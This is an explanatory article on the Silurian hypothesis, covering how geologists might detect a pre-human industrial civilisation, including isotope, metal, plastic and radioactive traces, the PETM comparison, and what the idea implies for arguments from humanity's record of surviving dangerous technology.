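# The Silurian hypothesis and the claim that people always adapt to dangerous technology

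## The Silurian hypothesis and the claim it is used against

The Silurian hypothesis is the idea that an industrial civilisation existed on Earth before humans, perhaps many millions of years earlier. Gavin Schmidt and Adam Frank named the idea in *The Silurian hypothesis* (2018). Schmidt, a climate modeller, was then director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, and Frank is an astrophysicist at the University of Rochester. They posed the hypothesis to find out whether geologists could detect such a civilisation from the rocks alone, though neither believes it existed. The thought experiment can also be used to reply to people who argue that humanity will survive the next dangerous technology because it has survived every one so far.

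### How the question arose

Schmidt had the idea first, as a joke. Around the turn of the century, he and other earth scientists were puzzling over the Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum (PETM), an abrupt natural warming about 56 million years ago. According to *What If Earth Hosted An Industrial Species Before Humans?* (Cottier, 2021), Schmidt wondered aloud at a dinner party whether industry might have caused the PETM, as it caused modern climate change. His colleagues enjoyed the idea, but nobody took it seriously.

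In 2017 Frank came to Schmidt's office to ask a question he expected to sound odd, which was whether any industrial civilisation, on any planet, would change its climate as humans are changing theirs. According to Paddison's CNN report of July 2026, *If another advanced civilization lived on Earth before us, would we know?*, Frank explained that he was looking at other planets because Earth had, of course, had no other civilisations. Schmidt interrupted him to ask, "How do you know that?" In Frank's 2018 essay for The Atlantic, *Was There a Civilization on Earth Before Humans?*, the assumption goes unspoken and Schmidt's line is longer, but the accounts otherwise match. Frank had no answer, and asked instead whether anyone could tell if there had been an earlier civilisation. That question became the subject of their paper.

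Frank's question has to be answered before Schmidt's. Geologists have found no sign of an earlier industrial civilisation, which is good evidence that there was none if they would have noticed one, but much weaker evidence if they could easily have missed it.

The hypothesis takes its name from a 1970 serial of the British science-fiction series *Doctor Who*, in which a nuclear research centre wakes the Silurians, a race of intelligent reptiles who have been hibernating underground since long before human civilisation. The name is a poor fit geologically. The real Silurian period ran from 443 to 416 million years ago, according to the University of Rochester's *We think we're the first advanced earthlings*, and Schmidt pointed out in a post on the blog RealClimate that this is too early for complex life on land.

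### What counts as an industrial civilisation

Schmidt and Frank define an industrial civilisation as one able to harness external energy sources at a global scale. Astrobiologists, who study the possibility of life beyond Earth, more often focus on radio, since they will never hear from a civilisation that cannot send signals. Energy use at a global scale might leave traces in rock because it alters the chemistry of the air and the sea, whereas radio broadcasts leave none.

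By this definition, humans have had an industrial civilisation for only about 300 of the roughly 300,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed. A species that farmed, kept laws and built in stone for a hundred thousand years, but had no energy sources other than muscle, wind and firewood, would not count. Schmidt and Frank explicitly exclude such societies, however sophisticated, and "probably" exclude any species that lived entirely in the ocean. Their paper therefore has little bearing on whether some earlier animal was intelligent.

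They also limit the search to the period from about 400 million years ago (400 Ma), when complex life arose on land in the Devonian period, to about 4 Ma. They chose the later limit because of how geologists reconstruct the past.

### Reading time from sediment

Much of what is known about that window comes from sediment: mud, sand and the shells of tiny organisms that settle on the floors of seas and lakes and slowly harden into rock. New material lands on top of old, so the lowest layer in an undisturbed sequence is the oldest, a principle geologists call superposition. Geologists can also use fossils to match layers in different places, because species succeed one another in a consistent order. Superposition and fossils show only the order of events. Scientists did not learn to calculate ages in years until the early twentieth century, when they began using the decay of radioactive elements.

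Sediment also holds chemical evidence. Many plankton build their shells from carbon and oxygen dissolved in seawater, and both elements come in several isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different masses. The mix of isotopes in a layer of shells reflects the composition and temperature of the sea where they grew. Geologists first noticed the PETM as a sudden spike in the carbon and oxygen isotopes of sediments.

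Ocean cores that go back many millions of years contain at most a few centimetres of sediment per thousand years, so three centuries fit into about one centimetre, which burrowing animals may have stirred. Schmidt and Frank expect the whole human industrial period to end up as a band a few centimetres thick. The movement of the Earth's plates also carries old ocean crust back into the interior, so the ocean floor has no sediment from before about 170 Ma. For more than half of their window, geologists have no deep-sea record and must rely on rocks on land.

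The oldest large stretch of land surface, in the Negev Desert in Israel, is only about 1.8 million years old. Older ground mostly appears in cross-section, in cliffs, boreholes and mines. Physical evidence from the last 2.5 million years is still plentiful, and includes the remains of Neanderthals and their cultures. The footprints of upright-walking human relatives at Laetoli in Tanzania are 3.7 million years old. A global industry from that period would be hard to miss. Schmidt and Frank judge the chance of finding a civilisation's objects, or the fossils of its builders, to be small beyond about 4 million years ago, so their question becomes worth asking for times before then.

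### Why astrobiologists care

The paper appeared in the *International Journal of Astrobiology*, which may seem a strange home for a question about Earth. The connection is the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake put forward in 1961 as a way of estimating N, the number of civilisations in the Milky Way that are sending out detectable signals:

N = R · f_p · n_e · f_l · f_i · f_c · L

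Here R is the average rate at which the galaxy forms stars, f_p is the fraction of stars with planets, and n_e is the average number of planets per star that could support life. Of those planets, f_l is the fraction on which life develops. f_i is the fraction of life-bearing planets that produce intelligent, civilised life, and f_c is the fraction of those civilisations that develop technology detectable from space. L is the number of years they remain detectable.

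Astronomers can now estimate R, f_p and n_e, but Earth is their only evidence for the next three terms. Schmidt and Frank observe that scientists argue about how often life began and how often intelligence evolved here, while nearly everyone takes Earth's value of f_c to be exactly 1. But if a planet can produce several industrial civilisations over its history, f_c can be greater than 1, which makes it an average count rather than a fraction. If Earth had produced two and were typical, the estimate of N would double.

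Frank and a colleague had published a result in 2016 that shows how much depends on these terms. They calculated that for humans to be the only technological life in the history of the universe, the chance of such life arising on each planet in its star's habitable zone (the range of distances at which water could be liquid) would have to be as low as 10⁻²⁴ to 10⁻²². If the true chance is much higher than that, other technological life has probably existed somewhere.

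L works in the opposite direction. In an interview for Vice's *A New Study Suggests There Could Have Been Intelligent Life on Earth*, Schmidt argued that a civilisation may be conspicuous for only a small part of its existence, because it either ruins itself or learns to be less wasteful. An observer could therefore miss almost all civilisations, in the galaxy or in the rocks. Our own conspicuous phase has lasted 300 years, less than a millionth of the 400 million years since complex life established itself on land.

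Knowing what a civilisation's remains look like would also help anyone who ever drills into the sediments of Mars or Venus. Mars had surface water 3.8 billion years ago, and Venus may have been habitable until about 700 million years ago.

### What the authors believe

Schmidt and Frank write that they "strongly doubt" that any industrial civilisation existed before ours. Their paper sets out what evidence for one would look like, so that a search would have a definite target. They also worry that people could attribute any odd layer of rock to a lost civilisation, and that no observation could then prove them wrong. They therefore insist on positive evidence before anyone proposes such a cause, and do not accept the lack of a good natural explanation as enough. In 2026, Paddison found that neither man had changed his mind, and found no sign that anyone had taken up their call for a closer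 search.

In Scientific American's *Could an Industrial Prehuman Civilization Have Existed on Earth before Ours?*, Jason Wright, a Pennsylvania State University astronomer who had published on a related question, predicted that people would take the paper to mean astronomers thought Silurians might have existed. That was roughly what happened. Schmidt told Cottier that "everybody and their dog" with an ancient-aliens podcast had wanted an interview.

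The paper offers those listeners very little. Stories about Atlantis, the lost continent of Mu or a forgotten high culture of the Ice Age concern human beings who lived thousands or tens of thousands of years ago. Schmidt and Frank are asking about other species, at least 4 million years ago. Their argument depends on the geological record being poor, and for the Ice Age it is good. Frank says in his Atlantic essay that statues and ruins are fine as evidence if one is interested in a few thousand years. The Earth has not had time to destroy all the ruins of an Ice Age civilisation, so their absence counts heavily against the story. Most of these legendary cultures would not meet the definition anyway, since few storytellers credit them with global industry.

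### The adaptation claim

The Silurian hypothesis is used against the claim that people will adapt to the next dangerous technology because they have adapted to every one so far.

This adaptation claim draws a conclusion about a new case from past ones, much as a driver trusts a bridge because it has carried traffic for fifty years. Such reasoning is often sound, but whether it is sound here depends partly on which past cases should count.

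A reference class is the set of cases used to estimate a probability, and the choice of class can change the estimate a good deal. Suppose a seventy-year-old smoker who runs marathons wants to know the chance of reaching ninety. Figures for smokers will be discouraging, figures for marathon runners much less so, and arithmetic alone can't settle which to use. The adaptation claim has the same problem. The record looks reassuring if the class is every technology that ever hurt anyone, which gives a large number of cases. But if the class is only technologies that could end civilisation, there are so few cases that even a clean record is weak support for the claim.

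Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by the members that survived to be counted. Mutual funds, which pool savers' money and invest it, are an example. S&P Global's *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* reports that 23% of American share funds in the bottom quarter for performance closed or merged into other funds within the following five years, compared with 10% of those in the top quarter. A saver who looks up the history of only the funds still on sale will therefore see too few of the failures, and will think fund managers are better at their jobs than they are.

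The distortion is modest for funds, and analysts can correct for it because a closed fund leaves its accounts behind. With human extinction, the distortion would be total, because nobody would be left to add the technology responsible to the list. The Silurian hypothesis is used against the adaptation claim because an earlier industrial civilisation that destroyed itself would be a failure that humans have not counted.

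Schmidt and Frank do not make this argument. The adaptation claim appears nowhere in their paper, and they consider only effects that are already clear, or foreseeable within a century, to avoid speculating about the ultimate fate of humanity. They come closest to the argument in conversation with journalists. According to Vice, one of their themes is that people might better appreciate how precarious their own position is if they consider that they may not have been first. Talking to Paddison, Frank wondered whether a species clever enough to develop technology is clever enough to cope with its effects on the climate. Neither remark is about how much a record of survival can prove, so anyone who uses the hypothesis for that purpose has to defend that step separately. Schmidt and Frank also warn in the paper that it is a bad idea to decide whether something is true by looking at what would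 follow if it were, and that caution applies here too.

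## What an industrial civilisation would leave in the rocks

Towns and cities are the most conspicuous remains of an industrial civilisation, but they are among the first to disappear. They cover less than 1% of the Earth's surface, and many stand on land that rain and rivers are eroding. A building there will not last for millions of years, however solid it is. A building can last that long only if it stands on sinking land, where mud or sand can bury it before it weathers away.

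Somebody must also find whatever evidence survives. Schmidt and Frank observe that the share of ancient land surface exposed by cliffs, boreholes and mines is far smaller than the share of modern land covered by cities. Finding land of exactly the right age may be a bigger problem than the small area exposed. If a thousand cuts went through land of that age, and 1% of it had been urban, about ten of them should pass through a town. But sediment on land builds up in bursts with long gaps between them, and an industrial period of 300 years can easily fall into a gap.

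Complex objects are rare finds even from recent times. The Antikythera mechanism, a geared Greek device from about 205 BC, has no known equal before the Renaissance. Schmidt and Frank do not expect anyone to find objects from a civilisation that existed more than about 4 million years ago, because so little old land surface or ocean floor is left to search.

### The odds of becoming a fossil

Schmidt and Frank are equally doubtful about finding fossils of the civilisation's builders. Few animals become fossils. Bones and shells are preserved more often than soft tissue, and remains are more likely to fossilise in dry country and on river plains than in tropical forest, where they rot quickly. Palaeontologists have only a few thousand nearly complete dinosaur skeletons, or a handful of animals per 100,000 years across thousands of species. Schmidt and Frank infer that a species as short-lived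 as *Homo sapiens* has been so far might be missing from the known fossils.

By a well-known estimate, people have found fossils of about one in every 80 million *Tyrannosaurus rex* that ever lived. *Vital statistics, absolute abundance and preservation rate of Tyrannosaurus rex* (Griebeler, 2023) explains the estimate. About 20,000 animals were alive at any one time, and the species lasted for about 127,000 generations, so roughly 2.5 billion lived in all. Public collections hold at least 32 individuals past the juvenile stage, and 2.5 billion divided by 32 is about 80 million.

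The 32 is a count, but the 2.5 billion depends on guesses about how densely the animals lived and how long the species survived, so the plausible range runs from one in 4.5 million to one in 1.3 billion. Griebeler used different assumptions about how many young survived to adulthood and got one in 52.5 million, with a similarly wide range.

Demographers estimate that about 117 billion humans have ever been born. At a rate of one in 80 million, future palaeontologists would find about 1,500 of them as fossils. Griebeler's rate gives about 2,200, and the wider range of rates gives between 90 and 26,000.

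Even that range understates the uncertainty, because human remains may be more or less likely to fossilise than those of tyrannosaurs. People live on every continent, often on river plains and deltas where burial is quick, and many cultures bury their dead, though others cremate them. A large share of the 117 billion died in infancy, when bones are small and fragile, whereas the tyrannosaur figures leave out the young. The rate also depends on where the rocks are and how thoroughly people have searched them. Where *T. rex* fossils are most common, the rate is about one in 16,000, which would raise the estimate from 1,500 fossil people to more than 7 million.

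Still, the exercise suggests that Schmidt and Frank's inference is too pessimistic for a species as numerous as ours. They reason from how long a species lasts, but its population matters too, and about 400,000 humans are alive now for every tyrannosaur that was alive at any one time. An earlier civilisation might have had a much smaller population. A skeleton is also poor evidence of industry. A palaeontologist who dug up a fossil human would learn that a large-brained primate had existed, but could not tell from its bones that it burned coal, although a dental filling would be evidence of technology.

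### A layer about a centimetre thick

Wind and water spread chemical traces around the world, which makes them easier to find than cities or skeletons. A geologist can detect them by drilling through the right layer, wherever the drill site is.

That layer would be thin. If mud settles on the deep-sea floor at 3 centimetres per 1,000 years, then 300 years of industry fills

3 cm × (300 ÷ 1,000) = 0.9 cm.

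*The Search for Technosignatures*, a review of possible signs of technology by Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), also puts all the pollution of the human industrial period within a single centimetre. Schmidt and Frank's estimate of a few centimetres is compatible with this, because the effects of industry continue long after it ends. For example, carbon dioxide from burnt coal keeps altering the sea.

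Burrowing animals commonly churn the top ten centimetres or so of the sea floor. If they mixed a 0.9-centimetre layer of polluted mud evenly through that depth, the concentration of any pollutant would fall to about a tenth. The layer would be thicker near coasts, where rivers drop their mud. Farming and deforestation have increased soil erosion, and engineers have straightened rivers such as the Mississippi so they carry more sediment out to sea, though dams hold some of it back.

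### Carbon and nitrogen

The carbon trace comes from fuel. Plants take up carbon-12 slightly more readily than carbon-13, so coal, oil and gas, which formed from living things, are short of carbon-13. Geologists express the balance as

δ¹³C = (R_sample ÷ R_standard − 1) × 1,000,

where R is the ratio of carbon-13 to carbon-12, and the result is in parts per thousand. Since the middle of the eighteenth century, people have burned more than half a trillion tonnes of fossil carbon, and this has lowered δ¹³C in the air and the surface ocean by about 1 part per thousand. Plankton shells preserve the change, and since both isotopes are stable, it can last as long as the shells do.

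Geologists call a sudden shift of this kind a carbon isotope excursion. Schmidt and Frank think it may be the trace that industrial civilisations are most likely to share, because fossil fuels are so energy-dense. Volcanoes and natural releases of methane can also cause an excursion, so finding one does not prove that there was industry.

The same shells would show the warming. Their oxygen isotope ratio shifts by about 0.2 parts per thousand for each degree Celsius, so the roughly 1°C of warming that Schmidt and Frank describe would leave only a small signal. Carbon dioxide also makes seawater more acidic, which dissolves shells on the sea floor. Burning a lot of fossil fuel can therefore destroy some of this evidence, although a band of mud with unusually few shells would also be evidence.

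Industrial civilisation changes the ratio of nitrogen-15 to nitrogen-14 in sediments, mainly through farming. Factories use the Haber-Bosch process to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia for enormous quantities of fertiliser, and burning fuel releases more nitrogen compounds. Researchers already find the change in sediments far from any town. Such a change can last more than 90 million years, since geologists have measured natural nitrogen shifts in rocks older than that.

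Fertiliser also washes into the sea, where it feeds microbes that use up the oxygen. Few burrowing animals can live in the resulting "dead zones", so the mud there keeps its fine layers, which would help to preserve evidence of the pollution.

### Metals

Mining and manufacturing release lead, chromium, antimony, gold, rhenium, platinum-group metals and rare earths faster than natural processes do. Rivers carry much of these metals to the coast, where Schmidt and Frank expect a spike in concentration. Metals don't rot, and although water moving through the sediment can spread them into neighbouring layers, metal spikes from natural events tens of millions of years ago are still measurable.

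Volcanic activity and changes in ocean chemistry also cause metal spikes, so a spike alone is limited evidence of an industrial civilisation. An unusual mixture of metals would be stronger evidence than a large amount of any one metal.

### Synthetic molecules

A molecule that only a factory can make would be much better evidence if it lasted. Chemists know a lot about how such molecules behave over decades, but very little about how they behave over millions of years.

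Many of the most durable synthetic compounds contain chlorine or fluorine, which bond very strongly to carbon. Polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), once common in electrical equipment, last for many hundreds of years in river mud, but that is only a ten-thousandth of the time that matters here. Vidal and colleagues add per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS), the "forever chemicals" in non-stick pans and firefighting foam, to the list of candidates. It is not known how long any of these would remain detectable in deep-sea mud.

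Some industrial gases have no known natural source, such as sulphur hexafluoride, which insulates electrical switches. Sunlight in the upper atmosphere destroys these gases within a few thousand years. A little dissolves in the ocean, but Schmidt and Frank knew of no study of how long the gases might survive in seabed mud. There is some evidence that microbes break down related compounds where there is no oxygen.

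Synthetic versions of natural molecules may be better evidence. Steroids and leaf waxes can survive in sediment for many millions of years, and factories now make steroids that no organism produces. Schmidt and Frank also suggest looking at chirality, or handedness. Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Living things almost always make only one form, while most industrial methods make both, so an even mixture in old sediment might have come from a factory.

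Vidal and colleagues warn that natural processes can also produce even mixtures of left- and right-handed molecules. Amino acids, for example, slowly drift towards an even mixture after an organism dies. The test would work best on molecules that keep their handedness over geological time.

### Plastics

Plastic can reach the deep-sea floor even though the most common kinds float. Sunlight and waves break floating plastic into tiny particles, which sink when small organisms settle on them and weigh them down, or when animals swallow them and pass them out in waste that sinks. Plastic lasts longer at the bottom because the water is cold and sunlight, which does most of the damage to plastic, doesn't reach it. Microbes may still break it down, but slowly, and only where the right species and enough oxygen are present.

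Schmidt and Frank say the ultimate fate of plastic in sediment is unclear, but that it has a high chance of lasting a very long time. The best support for that since their paper has come from fossils. In Scientific American's *Future Paleontologists Will Understand Modern Humans through Our 'Technofossils'*, the palaeontologist Sarah Gabbott describes a polymer made by some green algae that is almost identical to polyethylene, the plastic in shopping bags. The same algae have been found in 48-million-year-old rocks with the polymer apparently unchanged.

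This is good evidence that such a material can last for tens of millions of years. It is weaker evidence that most plastic will, because nobody can count the algae that decayed, and manufacturers mix in dyes and other additives that algae don't use. Gabbott herself says nobody knows how long our materials will last.

### Radioactive elements

Radioactive elements are the one trace whose survival anyone can calculate exactly. The half-life is the time in which half the atoms of an isotope decay, and the fraction left after a time t is

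2^(−t ÷ half-life).

Plutonium-239, the usual explosive in nuclear weapons, has a half-life of about 24,100 years. More than 2,300 half-lives have passed since the PETM 56 million years ago, so none from that time would be left. Plutonium-244 has a half-life of 80.8 million years, so about 62% would remain after the same period. Schmidt and Frank also propose curium-247, which occurs in nuclear waste and forms in nuclear explosions. Vidal and colleagues add iodine-129, a by-product of nuclear tests that is very rare in nature.

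| Isotope | Half-life | Left after 4 million years | Left after 56 million years | Left after 400 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium-239 | 24,100 years | none | none | none |
| Curium-247 | 15 million years | 83% | 8% | about 1 atom in 100 million |
| Iodine-129 | 15.7 million years | 84% | 8% | about 1 atom in 50 million |
| Plutonium-244 | 80.8 million years | 97% | 62% | 3% |

Plutonium-244 would also be a useful marker because Schmidt and Frank know of no natural source on Earth. Exploding stars make it, and only a trace arrives from space. Even with 62% of the isotope remaining, a small release would leave too little to detect, so they expect a detectable layer only if a civilisation had spread a large amount, as a major nuclear war might. A civilisation that never used nuclear fission, or used it carefully, would leave no such layer.

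### The footprint paradox

Schmidt and Frank argue that a civilisation that lasted longer would not necessarily be easier to find. They reason that a wasteful civilisation either ruins itself or reforms, so one that lasts must have become cleaner and leaves less behind each year.

Suppose one civilisation pollutes at our rate for 300 years and another at a hundredth of our rate for 30,000 years. Both release the same total. The first civilisation's pollution would lie in 0.9 centimetres of deep-sea mud. The second's would be spread through 90 centimetres at a hundredth of the concentration, and a geologist might well mistake that layer for ordinary mud, even though the civilisation that left it lasted a hundred times as long.

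The paradox applies fully only to a civilisation that was clean from the start, or nearly so. Cleaning up later does not remove the layer from the dirty years. If humans gave up fossil fuels tomorrow, the carbon they have already burned would still leave a trace. Schmidt and Frank allow that a civilisation might have run on solar, hydroelectric or geothermal power, which would greatly reduce its traces. Nobody knows whether a species could build a global industry that way without first burning fuel.

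### Zalasiewicz's objection

The geologist Jan Zalasiewicz, an emeritus professor at the University of Leicester, thinks Schmidt and Frank make the geological record sound much worse than it is. He told Paddison that they underestimate both how well fossilisation works and how much modern humans have changed the planet. He leaves open the possibility that dinosaurs sang arias, but is comfortable ruling out an earlier civilisation like the present one, which he describes as "energy-guzzling, manipulative, constructional, and producing waste in colossal quantities".

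In their book *Discarded* (2025), Zalasiewicz and Gabbott argue that waste can last in the rocks, mainly because people now make objects from materials tougher than bone and then bury them. They call manufactured things that end up in rock technofossils. Concrete is chemically close to limestone and shale, which last almost indefinitely. The tiny ball in a ballpoint pen is often tungsten carbide, and fragments of it should still be in the ground millions of years from now, according to National Geographic's *What the archaeologists of the future will discover about us*. Even paper may survive, since Zalasiewicz considers a book at least as likely to fossilise as a leaf, and fossil leaves are abundant in the right rocks.

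How waste is buried matters as much to its preservation as what it is made of. According to Dawe's review *Discarded* (2026), waste needs to be buried quickly, preferably where there is little oxygen. A modern landfill often provides both conditions, as well as a plastic liner. Heat, pressure and underground fluids would still alter the contents, and mountain-building could crumple them, but these processes also affect ordinary fossils.

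Zalasiewicz also thinks some cities could escape erosion. Subways, drains and cables are already underground, and where the land is sinking and the sea is rising, sediment may cover much of what is above them too. Grist reports that Zalasiewicz and Gabbott think entire cities such as New Orleans could survive this way. Zalasiewicz imagines the buried parts of New Orleans or Amsterdam one day appearing in the side of a cliff.

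The quantity of waste helps his case. If a civilisation of eight billion people discarded 125 durable objects each, it would leave a trillion. Later geologists who found them at the *T. rex* rate of one in 80 million would have 12,500. This estimate is crude because most of the objects would lie together in dumps, and geologists might find several dumps or none. But it shows why the rarity of dinosaur skeletons is a poor guide to how rare rubbish would be.

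Recent work also supports him on the scale of human change. Eco News' *Global evidence reveals the scale of humanity's imprint in Earth's geology* (2026) describes a review of 12 sites on five continents, including lake beds, coral reefs, ice and peat. The review's 29 authors found fallout from nuclear tests, by-products of burning fuel, and altered carbon and nitrogen, all appearing or strengthening at almost the same time in the mid-twentieth century. Traces of industry and bomb tests had reached the stalagmites of an Italian cave, though the soil above had delayed and weakened them, and some markers were too faint to detect. ECOticias' *Human impacts on life now look like those of asteroid strikes* (2026) describes a Leicester-led comparison of the present with 31 upheavals in the Earth's past, which found that only the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs degraded life faster than humans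 are doing now.

Schmidt and Frank expect the fossils of many species to stop abruptly at the human layer, while those of rats, mice and cats appear on islands and continents where these animals had never lived before.

This evidence does not quite settle the question. The 12 sites show how widely the markers have spread after about 70 years, but most ice, peat and cave deposits will not survive for 50 million years. Zalasiewicz points out that uplift and erosion may also expose a buried landfill after tens of millions of years, and weathering will then start to destroy the technofossils in it. When Paddison put the criticism to him, Frank welcomed it as the way science is supposed to work, but did not answer it in detail.

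Zalasiewicz seems to have the stronger argument about a civilisation that closely resembled ours. One with billions of members, landfills and concrete cities on sinking deltas ought to have left something geologists would have noticed by now, especially if it existed within the last few tens of millions of years. His confidence is harder to justify for some of the other civilisations Schmidt and Frank have in mind. Their definition requires energy use on a global scale, and a species could meet it with a small population, no plastics and far less waste.

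### Whether the Anthropocene is official

Zalasiewicz has spent much of his career arguing that geology should formally recognise the human layer. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen popularised the name Anthropocene at the start of this century, and in 2009 geologists set up a working group, led at first by Zalasiewicz, to decide whether the Anthropocene should be an official unit of geological time. The question was still undecided when Schmidt and Frank published their paper.

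The group proposed that the Holocene, the epoch that began about 11,700 years ago, had ended around 1950. A new epoch needs a reference point in a particular body of rock or sediment, and the group chose 15 centimetres of mud from Crawford Lake in Ontario. In March 2024 the responsible subcommission rejected the proposal. *The Anthropocene*, a background note from the International Union of Geological Sciences, gives the result as 12 votes to 4, with 3 abstentions.

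Most of the objections were about how to draw a boundary. Some geologists thought an epoch shorter than a human lifetime made little sense beside units that span thousands or millions of years. Others pointed out that people had been altering the planet since the first farms, at different times in different places, so no single date would work. Several preferred to call the Anthropocene an event, like the rise of oxygen in the early atmosphere, which has no formal boundary either. The International Union of Geological Sciences approved the vote and said that the word would remain an invaluable description of human impact (IUGS, 2024).

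Sidik (2025) reports in *Anthropocene deserves official recognition, some experts maintain* that several scientists involved in the proposal still argue that the magnitude of the change matters more than how recently it began. In October 2026 four researchers called for an independent inquiry into the vote, according to בליזובסקי (2026) in *הקרב על האנתרופוקן מתחדש*, a Hebrew-language report. They question whether all the voters were eligible, while officials involved in the decision insist that they followed the rules. The geological time scale has not changed. Granados Mateo (2026) finds in *What the Anthropocene rejection reveals about scientific cultures* that no proposal to reopen the matter has gained much support within the commission responsible.

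The dispute over the Anthropocene hardly affects whether anyone could detect us in the distant future. The Anthropocene Working Group chose 1952 as the starting date largely because plutonium from bomb tests left a sharp, convenient line in modern mud. Most of that plutonium is plutonium-239, and in a million years less than one atom in a trillion will be left.

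## Telling an industrial layer from a natural one

An industrial civilisation could leave a few centimetres of mud in which carbon-13 drops, metal concentrations rise and many of the shells have dissolved. But geologists already know of many similar layers and attribute them to natural causes. The PETM, which gave Schmidt the idea for the hypothesis, left the layer most like the one we are leaving now. A civilisation's traces could therefore survive for tens of millions of years and reach a laboratory without being recognised.

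### The closest match

About 56 million years ago, a huge amount of carbon entered the air and sea, perhaps in less than 5,000 years. Schmidt and Frank put the warming that followed at 5 to 7°C. The ratio of carbon-13 to carbon-12 fell by more than 3 parts per thousand. Much of the isotope evidence comes from the shells of single-celled organisms called foraminifera, and between 30 and 50% of the bottom-dwelling types became extinct. Schmidt and Frank estimate that the episode lasted 100,000 to 200,000 years. A newer estimate, in *Assessing the Duration of the Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum* (2025), is about 269,000 years, mainly because the recovery was slow.

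Forests collapsed as well. *Widespread terrestrial ecosystem disruption at the onset of the Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum* (Nelissen, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports counts of pollen and spores in a core from the seabed off Norway. Conifer pollen fell from more than 100,000 grains per gram of sediment to fewer than 200, while fern spores rose to about 40% of the total. Most of the ferns belonged to a family that colonises burnt or disturbed ground, and the same mud contains charcoal. Ferns also surged in the North Sea region, Spitsbergen, the eastern United States and southern Australia.

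Many of the traces humans will leave also appear in PETM rocks. Levels of vanadium, zinc, molybdenum and chromium spiked, shells dissolved, and in many places more clay washed off the land. Mammals and lizards spread across North America, much as rats and cats have recently spread around the world. Schmidt and Frank conclude that almost every change found so far in the PETM is similar in direction and size to the human one.

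The table below compares the two. The estimates of how much carbon the PETM released, and how fast, come from Jiang, Cui and colleagues (2025), *Millennial-timescale thermogenic CO2 release preceding the Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum*. The current emissions come from the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), which projects 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels this year, equivalent to 10.4 billion tonnes of carbon (a tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide).

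| | PETM | Humans so far |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon released | about 2,000 to more than 13,000 billion tonnes | more than 500 billion tonnes |
| Carbon released per year | 0.3 to 1.7 billion tonnes | 10.4 billion tonnes from fossil fuels in 2026 (11.8 billion including deforestation and other land use) |
| Length of the release | perhaps under 5,000 years, though estimates run from a few hundred to 20,000 | about 300 years |
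| Warming | 5 to 7°C | about 1°C when Schmidt and Frank wrote, and slightly under 1.5°C now |
| Fall in carbon isotope ratio | more than 3 parts per thousand | about 1 part per thousand |
| Fall in the pH of surface seawater | about 0.3 | about 0.1 |
| Bottom-dwelling foraminifera lost | 30 to 50% of types | no comparable loss known |
| Length of the whole episode | 100,000 to 200,000 years, or about 269,000 on the newer estimate | still under way |

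The current warming figure, a little below 1.5°C, is an inference from the Global Carbon Project's calculation that people can emit another 150 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, less than four years' worth, before warming reaches 1.5°C.

Humans are releasing carbon 6 to 35 times as fast as it was released during the Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum (PETM), but have released much less in total. At the 2026 rate, burning fossil fuels would take about 190 to 1,250 years to release as much carbon as was released during the PETM. A civilisation like ours could therefore have caused a release of that size by burning fuel for a few centuries longer than we have.

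### Where the carbon came from

Many researchers attribute the PETM to the North Atlantic Igneous Province, a vast outpouring of magma around the time Greenland was separating from Europe. Some of the magma pushed into the seabed and baked the organic matter there, which released carbon dioxide and methane. In rocks from western China, Jiang and colleagues found a peak in mercury, which volcanoes emit, about 26,000 years before the PETM began. They caution that rivers and plant matter can also supply mercury, and that their site contained little mercury overall.

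The Norwegian core is more direct evidence. It comes from a crater that hot fluids and gas opened in the seabed above the magma. The crater must be older than the PETM mud that fills it, as we would expect if the escaping gas helped start the warming.

The first warming then released more carbon. Nelissen and colleagues simulated what would happen if plant growth on land fell by half, and found that about 1,400 billion tonnes of carbon would move from plants and soils into the air.

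Carbon isotopes can also help to identify the source. On the scale that geologists use, carbon from the Earth's mantle is at about −6 parts per thousand. Buried organic matter, which is what fossil fuels form from, is at about −27, and methane from microbes is at about −60. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Massive release of predominantly magmatic carbon drove an Early Jurassic hyperthermal*, cite an average of −11 for the carbon that entered the air and sea in the PETM. If that carbon was a mixture of burnt fuel and mantle carbon, the share of fuel, f, follows from

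−11 = −27f − 6(1 − f),

which gives f = 0.24. Any methane in the mixture would leave even less room for fuel. Burnt coal and oil could therefore have supplied at most about a quarter of the carbon, so industry can't have been the main cause if −11 is right.

A quarter of the largest estimates would still be about 3,000 billion tonnes, several times what humans have burned. But baked seabed mud and dying forests could have supplied that carbon just as well as industry, because their carbon would have had much the same isotope ratio as coal. The isotopes can therefore be evidence against an industrial source if the average is close to the mantle's, but an average close to coal's isn't evidence for one.

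### Seas without oxygen

The ocean anoxic events resemble the PETM in several ways. Large parts of the sea lost their oxygen, in some cases for up to a million years, and organic matter that would normally have decayed built up on the seabed as black shale. The Cretaceous period had three major events, about 132, 120 and 93 million years ago, and the Jurassic had one about 183 million years ago. Many began with a fall in carbon-13. The rocks also show signs of a disturbed nitrogen cycle and high levels of metals such as cadmium, chromium and nickel. The dead zones off modern farming regions would leave roughly the same traces if they spread.

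The usual explanation is again that volcanic carbon dioxide warmed the planet, and heavier runoff carried nutrients into the sea, where they depleted oxygen as fertiliser does today. In at least one of the smaller events, the deep water seems to have stagnated because the sea had separated into layers that did not mix.

Chen and colleagues fitted a climate model to carbon isotope records of the Jurassic event from 38 sites. They estimate that about 18,000 billion tonnes of carbon entered the air and sea, most of it from magma in what are now southern Africa and Antarctica. The release peaked at 0.16 billion tonnes a year, about a seventieth of the modern rate. But their result depends on the dating. When they shifted the carbon dioxide record against the isotope record, within the dating uncertainty, the average isotope value of the source carbon moved from about −14 to between −22 and −25,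 close to the value for fossil fuel.

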